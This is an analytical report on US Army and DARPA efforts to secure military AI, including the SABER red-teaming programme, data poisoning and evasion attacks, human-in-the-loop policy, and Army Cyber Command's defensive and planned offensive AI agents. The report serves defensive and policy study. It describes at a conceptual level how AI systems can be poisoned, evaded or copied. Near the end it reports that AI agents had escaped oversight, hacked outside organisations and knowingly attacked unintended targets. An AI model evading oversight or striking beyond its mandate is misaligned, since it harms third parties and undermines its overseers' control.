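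The first serious security problems to become public were described in a September 2025 Army memo, which rated the prototype "very high risk" because an adversary could gain lasting access without anyone noticing. According to the memo, which the Reuters reporter Mike Stone saw, the Army could not control who saw what, monitor what users did or verify that the software was secure. Anduril, the lead contractor, called this an outdated snapshot and said it had already dealt with the concerns (BNN Bloomberg, 2025). These faults are not specific to AI, but they support the working group's view that protecting a model is not enough, because an intruder with undetected access to the platform may not need an adversarial example.

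By August 2026, the Army was scanning every application before it joined the platform, and Army Cyber Command was running its own assessments, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). In one recent test, monitoring tools detected an application behaving oddly and isolated it automatically. Axios does not mention the institute or its framework, so Bastian's interview remains the evidence for the institute's part. Minadeo (2025) reported in *Project Linchpin undergoing revamp, name change to match NGC2 advances* that Linchpin was due for a new name and a merger into the same command network.

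### Were the existing frameworks inadequate?

Bastian told AFCEA that the frameworks from NIST and MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, "don't really address" weaknesses specific to AI. That was too sweeping even in 2024. In 2020 Shipp and colleagues had referred readers to NIST's draft taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and the taxonomy's 2025 edition also covers generative AI. Since 2021 MITRE has published ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. Bastian may have been thinking of MITRE's older catalogues, ATT&CK and D3FEND, which mainly cover conventional cyber attacks and defences.

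His complaint is more convincing as a complaint about testing. A red team can learn from a catalogue which attacks exist, but not how to carry them out against a moving vehicle or how to score the result. Bastian said that the Army office that usually performs red teaming had never done it "from a counter-AI perspective", and that there was no large pool of trained people with suitable tools. He expected building the capability to take another couple of years. Army officials' requests support his point about tools. In August 2024, they asked industry to help develop ways to test AI, Breaking Defense reported.

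### SABER

Bastian took up the problem at DARPA as programme manager of SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness). DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) confirms his role. His DARPA profile, *Nathaniel Bastian*, lists all his West Point posts as past, including the one at the Robotics Research Center.

*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) outlines for potential bidders a plan to build a model red team for AI systems on the battlefield. Under the plan, the team should combine physical tricks, adversarial AI, cyber attacks and electronic warfare. For example, it might camouflage an object while interfering with the data link from a sensor. The plan has two nine-month exercises. In the first, the red team tries to reduce the average speed of a self-driving ground vehicle,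 and in the second it tries to make a drone's missions fail.

Each exercise contains four experiments, which score the red team's effectiveness, R:

R = 1 / (θ₁P + θ₂T + θ₃C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, each on a common scale, and the three weights, θ, add up to 1. If an attack slows a vehicle from 20 to 10 kilometres an hour, P is 0.5. If T and C are also 0.5 and the weights are equal, R is 2. The programme's goal is to raise R by 40% by the last experiment.

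This score measures the red team's progress, not the danger to the vehicle. If the team halved both its time and its cost, R would rise to 3, a 50% improvement, even though the attack slowed the vehicle no further. The slides also define P inconsistently for the drone. The numerator is the mission failure rate, so causing more failures would lower the red team's score. Using the success rate under attack instead would fix this and match the general definition of P on the same slide.

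SABER has the best-documented link to the institute's research, through Bastian, a former institute scientist. His 2025 diagram of an AI pipeline reuses many of the stages from his 2022 lecture and marks eight places to attack it. In an interview for SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, he brought to his new job an argument he and his co-authors had made in 2020, complaining that security work had been "overly focused on the model". These documents do not show that the institute took part in SABER, and Bastian did not include it among the government partners he named in the interview.

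The programme is still new. BAE Systems received a $3.9 million contract on 1 February 2026, according to SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026). In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million award that includes field tests. If the 24-month schedule began with the BAE contract, SABER would finish in early 2028, well after the couple of years Bastian predicted in 2024. According to DARPA's programme page, *SABER*, the attacks have not yet been "practically demonstrated in operational settings". The same is true of the institute's evasion experiments, which all took place in laboratories.

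### Army testing in 2026

SABER covers systems that classify, detect and navigate, but excludes large language models, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). The Army has a separate tool for those, the Army Responsible-AI Guardrail Utility System (ARGUS), which its Communications-Electronics Command developed internally. According to Hochenberg's *CECOM ASIC hosts Summer 2026 System Security Engineering Forum* (2026), ARGUS runs more than 1,000 tests for faults such as prompt injection, bias and harmful output, and can also block malicious prompts while a model is in use. Like PROTECT, it runs automated attacks before deployment, but Hochenberg does not mention PROTECT or the institute, so the similarity shows only a shared concern.

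The same is true of a March 2026 request to industry from the Army's Armaments Center, which develops weapons and ammunition. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Army eyes artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning assurance* (2026) reports that the centre wants ways to detect poisoned data and manipulated inputs, and to certify training data sets. It also wants new standards for accepting AI software. Engineers can normally trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it, but they cannot do this with a trained model. These problems closely match those in the 2020 paper, but by 2026 many researchers outside the institute had also described them.

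The 2026 National Defense Authorization Act requires the Defense Department to secure its AI models and the data used to train them, according to Finch's opinion article *Securing Artificial Intelligence is Vital to New Command, Control Network*. The requirement covers a subject the institute studies, but it is not evidence that the institute's research influenced the law.

The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) lists the institute as a partner, alongside US Cyber Command and Army Cyber Command, in an exercise held at the Pentagon on 27 April 2026. Fourteen executives from companies including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI considered a future crisis in the Indo-Pacific in which an enemy used AI to attack Army networks faster than people could respond. They had to identify existing AI tools that would help the defenders, and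 the Army hoped to test promising ones within 30 to 90 days. The Army does not describe what the institute contributed. The exercise focused on using AI agents to defend networks and did not test whether an enemy could fool those agents.

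## Human control of targeting systems and cyber agents

In 2022 Starck and colleagues argued that a person should stay involved wherever the military uses AI, because an enemy may fool an AI system in ways that testing did not reveal. Their essay appeared in a series on competition with rival powers that the Army Cyber Institute ran with the Modern War Institute, another West Point research centre.

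### The armoured vehicle example

The essay describes an imagined system that learns to identify enemy armoured vehicles from images. Its developers need many pictures of each vehicle, from different angles, in different light and in infrared. Starck and colleagues point out that analysts could not check so many images one by one.

In the poisoning attack, the enemy paints a red star on vehicles it suspects are under surveillance, and the system learns that enemy armoured vehicles have red stars. When war starts, the enemy removes the stars so that the system misses the vehicles. The enemy can also paint stars on civilian vehicles so that the system identifies them as military. Starck and colleagues compare this to Operation Quicksilver, in which the Allies invented an army under George Patton to mislead the Germans before the Normandy invasion. They think checking the data in detail would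 take too long, and prefer general rules for managing data, technical controls, and trained people at every stage of the system's life.

The attack would probably be harder than the essay suggests. A model trained on both marked and unmarked vehicles would tend to learn their shapes as well as the stars, so the enemy would have to mark nearly every vehicle that the United States photographed. Analysts could then notice the pattern without checking every image. If nine in ten images showed a star, a random sample of fifty would include about 45 images with stars. Recognising the stars as a trick would be harder, because the labels are correct and armies often paint symbols on vehicles.

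To illustrate evasion, Starck and colleagues imagine an autonomous scout trained on tanks in desert camouflage. The enemy repaints its tanks in woodland colours, and the scout fails to report them. They also describe an experiment in which researchers changed a photograph of a panda so slightly that people saw no difference, but a model confidently identified it as a gibbon. The two attacks need different access, because a tank crew can repaint its tank but cannot change the pixels in an American camera's image. Starck and colleagues propose testing the system against known attacks before deployment and keeping a human in the loop "where possible" during use. More varied training images would also help against repainting.

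The enemy copies the system by sending out different types of vehicle and watching which ones provoke a response. This is slow and the enemy loses vehicles, but it eventually reveals what the system treats as a threat. Starck and colleagues recommend keeping strict track of equipment such as drones and smart goggles, and letting only authorised users see the system's outputs. Restricting access to the outputs would do little against this attack, because the enemy can see the responses on the battlefield. Having a person decide on each response might help more, since the enemy would then observe a mixture of the model's judgement and the person's.

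The inference attack can reveal what data the system was trained on. If the United States trained it on classified images of an enemy's new weapon, the enemy could query the system, discover that those images were in the training data, and learn that the weapon was no longer secret. Starck and colleagues leave this mainly to policy. Commanders must decide who may use the system and how much classified data to train it on, knowing that leaving data out may make it less accurate.

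They conclude that a human must remain in the loop in any use of AI. They also conclude that the United States should keep investing in AI, although it might not gain a strategic advantage, because rivals want the same advantage and both sides cannot have it. They add that privacy law and social norms may leave the United States with less data, and that it may struggle to recruit and keep specialists. The privacy argument barely applies to their own example, since American privacy law hardly restricts photographs of foreign tanks.

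Maxwell (2020) was already cautious about popular expectations of military AI in *Artificial Intelligence is the Future of Warfare (Just Not in the Way You Think)*, and repeats that caution in the 2022 essay.

The essay gives less support to the conclusion about human control. Starck and colleagues recommend keeping people in the loop to counter poisoning and evasion, but other measures to counter copying and inference. "Where possible" is also a weaker requirement than "in any use", and the essay's closing discussion covers only strategic advantage.

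### What a human reviewer can catch

How much a reviewer helps depends on what the system shows them. Suppose the enemy paints red stars on buses and the poisoned system reports armoured vehicles. A reviewer who sees the images will recognise buses and refuse the strike, even if they don't realise that someone poisoned the training data. A reviewer who sees only a map symbol and a confidence score has no way to tell that the targets are buses.

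Missed targets are a harder problem, because a repainted tank that the system overlooks never reaches the reviewer. Someone would have to search the unflagged images to find it. If the system examines 10,000 images an hour and flags 50, and a reviewer needs ten seconds for each, checking the flagged images takes about eight minutes, while checking all 10,000 takes almost 28 hours. Checking a random sample would take less time and might reveal that the enemy had repainted a whole brigade, but would probably miss a single tank.

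A reviewer can sometimes catch a system's error even when the change that caused it is invisible. Anyone looking at the altered panda would still see a panda and know that "gibbon" was wrong. Errors are harder to catch with a distant shape in an infrared image, where the reviewer may have to rely on the system's label. They are harder still to catch in network traffic, because even an expert cannot recognise an attack in a row of measurements as easily as a panda in a photograph. The institute's evasion experiments therefore make human review look less reliable for intrusion detectors than for tank recognition.

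Starck and colleagues offer a partial reply by calling for people to be involved from data collection onwards. Someone who examines the training images may notice the stars, and a tester may discover that the system fails on woodland camouflage. This is a stronger safeguard than asking one person to approve each strike. However, a crew under missile attack may have only seconds to respond, and the essay does not explain who should decide when human review is no longer possible.

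### US policy on autonomous weapons

US policy does not ban lethal autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop for every weapon. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that this means humans must be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but need not control it manually.

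The rules depend mainly on who selects the target:

| Type of weapon | Common name | The person's role | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Human in the loop | Selects the target or group of targets | Not required |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Human on the loop | Can monitor the weapon and stop it | Required, except for certain defensive uses against objects such as missiles |
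| Autonomous without supervision | Human out of the loop | Activates the weapon, which then selects targets | Required, except for certain non-lethal uses against objects |

Where the directive requires senior review, three senior officials must approve the weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need, but the department must then notify Congress. One exception to the review requirement covers supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle individually.

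A fire-and-forget missile counts as "human in the loop" once an operator has chosen its target, and so would a weapon whose operator chose the target on the advice of a poisoned model. The category alone therefore offers little protection against the attacks in the 2022 essay. Other parts of the Department of Defense directive offer more, because they require AI in weapons to be resilient against "adversarial attacks and spoofing" and tests to include adversaries who adapt. But the directive excludes unarmed platforms, so it would not cover an unarmed scout used only for reconnaissance.

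Critics object to the word "appropriate", and Human Rights Watch (2023) argued that the 2023 revision missed a chance to clarify it. The government's position, in a 2018 white paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, is that no single level of human judgement suits every weapon and situation. That is reasonable for a policy covering both missile defence and long-range strikes, but it makes a breach hard to identify. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) raises the related problem that people do not agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon.

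*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report from the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress. Officials told the office that AI weapons and other projects did not always closely follow the Pentagon's own guidelines. The projects it surveyed included target recognition and counter-camouflage, the subjects of the vehicle example.

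*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that on 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. A week later Senator Gallego (2026) asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how the department would limit the risks if a new version shortened testing or reduced human judgement.

A Senate Armed Services Committee draft would write more specific requirements into law. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control, and the system would have to record why it selected a target. Those records could help investigators trace a mistake to a feature such as a red star. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon, and Liang considered the Senate text's prospects uncertain. Liang also reports that the Pentagon proposed cutting the budget of its independent testing office by two-thirds,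 although the Senate draft would give that office more work.

### The institute's work on cyber agents

Directive 3000.09 also excludes cyberspace capabilities, where the pressure to act without waiting for a person is especially strong. In the AFCEA interview, Bastian described two approaches to the problem, one that helps a human operator decide faster and one that lets software choose the response.

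ACCOLADE (Augmented Cyber Cognition with Operational Learning Automation of Deployed Expertise) takes the first approach. It uses data on how people interact with their computers to help cyber operators, and may recommend a junior operator's next task. Bastian compared it to Clippy, the animated paper clip that once offered help in Microsoft Office, and expected it to be useful in training and operations.

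ACCOLADE keeps a human in the loop by leaving the decision to the operator. But a junior operator is probably the person least able to recognise a bad recommendation. If the software learns from operators' behaviour, their mistakes could also affect its recommendations, as could the actions of an intruder using a stolen account.

For the second approach, Bastian's team was training defensive agents with reinforcement learning, the method that *Deep PackGen* used to disguise packets. Over many simulated attacks, an agent learns which responses, such as isolating a computer or blocking an address, earn the highest score. Bastian called the result a "dynamic playbook" because the agent can change its response with the situation instead of following a fixed list of steps. The team was also researching AI that would both detect and repair damage. Bastian gave no test results for the agents or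 for ACCOLADE.

An invented example shows how an enemy could exploit such an agent. The agent loses 5 points for isolating a server, because service is interrupted, and 100 points for ignoring a real break-in. Isolation always stops the break-in, so the agent should isolate the server whenever it estimates the chance of a break-in at more than 5%. An intruder who disguises the traffic so that the estimate falls from 60% to 3% can continue without being stopped. An enemy can also make harmless traffic look suspicious, so that the agent shuts down healthy servers. A person who approves each isolation could prevent the needless shutdowns, but wouldn't be alerted to the disguised break-in because the agent wouldn't propose isolating that server.

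The institute's neuro-symbolic project, TrinityNS, could give such a person more information on which to base a decision. *ACI team receives $1 million of $6.4 million DARPA award* (Dower-Rogers, 2023) describes it as a four-year project with Carnegie Mellon University, the University of California, Los Angeles, and the research organisation SRI International. Bastian led the institute's part with Robert Thomson, a cognitive scientist. The partners planned a shared picture of the battlefield that would include reasons for its recommendations.

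In the vehicle example, a neural network might look for tracks, a turret and a gun, and explicit rules might require all three before the system reported a tank, so a red star on a bus would not be enough. An attacker could still try to make the network detect a nonexistent turret, but a reviewer could check that detection against the image. Bastian also hoped the method would learn from less data, which would reduce one of the disadvantages that Starck and colleagues feared. The announcement dates from the start of the project, so it gives aims but no results.

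### Army Cyber Command's agents

By autumn 2026 Army Cyber Command was using AI agents on live military networks. Its Task Force Lexington, set up in April, had about eight to ten members, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*. They created agents for specific jobs, such as data engineer and host analyst, and took about 45 days to build and train agents that imitated human workflows. By August the command had 17 groups of agents searching the Defense Department's network every day. It avoided commercial frontier models, partly because of their cost.

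Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said its staff ask every day whether a person or an agent should be responsible for a given risk. As of August, he said, "humans are all responsible for risk". Eubank presented this as the current arrangement, whereas Starck and colleagues had called for human involvement in any use of AI.

In October Eubank explained how the arrangement might change. The task force had planned an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026). Agents first work in an isolated test environment, then move into the Army's network under supervision, and the command loosens their restrictions as they improve. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that a governance board decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised. Deciding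 task by task is more practical than setting one rule for all AI, since a mistake in a draft report usually matters less than one that disconnects a unit.

Eubank said that all work still had a human in the loop and that the agents checked in with people daily. Whether a daily check meets the usual definition of "in the loop" depends on what the agents may do between checks. A person can still approve any response if the agents only search for problems. But if they can change the network, a reviewer may learn of a mistake only after it has taken effect, which is closer to having a human on the loop.

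The time savings will make thorough review harder to maintain. Eubank said an agent could finish in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. Even if checking the work took only a tenth as long as doing it by hand, it would take about 18 days, nine times as long as the agent took. The command could check only a sample, but some errors would then get through.

Eubank said none of the agents had "strayed" and credited tight restrictions. This was notable because Lawrence reported the same year that agents from leading AI companies had escaped oversight and hacked outside organisations. Eubank's claim is encouraging, but he is the commander responsible for the programme, and the claim covers only a few months of narrow tasks. It also does not address whether an enemy could deliberately fool the agents, which is the institute's main question. The reports on Task Force Lexington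 do not mention the institute, although part of its job is to support Army Cyber Command.

The command also wants agents that can attack. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the command sent potential contractors documents describing a programme called ECHOTRIBBLE. Its agents would move through computer systems on their own, then identify and "neutralize" targets, which could mean disabling or deleting them. The programme is at an early stage, so it does not contradict Eubank's account of current work.

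David Krueger, a machine learning professor who campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, told Biddle that such a mandate was "incredibly dangerous" because AI systems had already knowingly attacked unintended targets. An enemy might also provoke an attack on the wrong target by making a third party's computers resemble its own, much as the enemy in the 2022 essay paints red stars on civilian vehicles. The senior review in Directive 3000.09 would not apply to ECHOTRIBBLE because it is a cyberspace capability.
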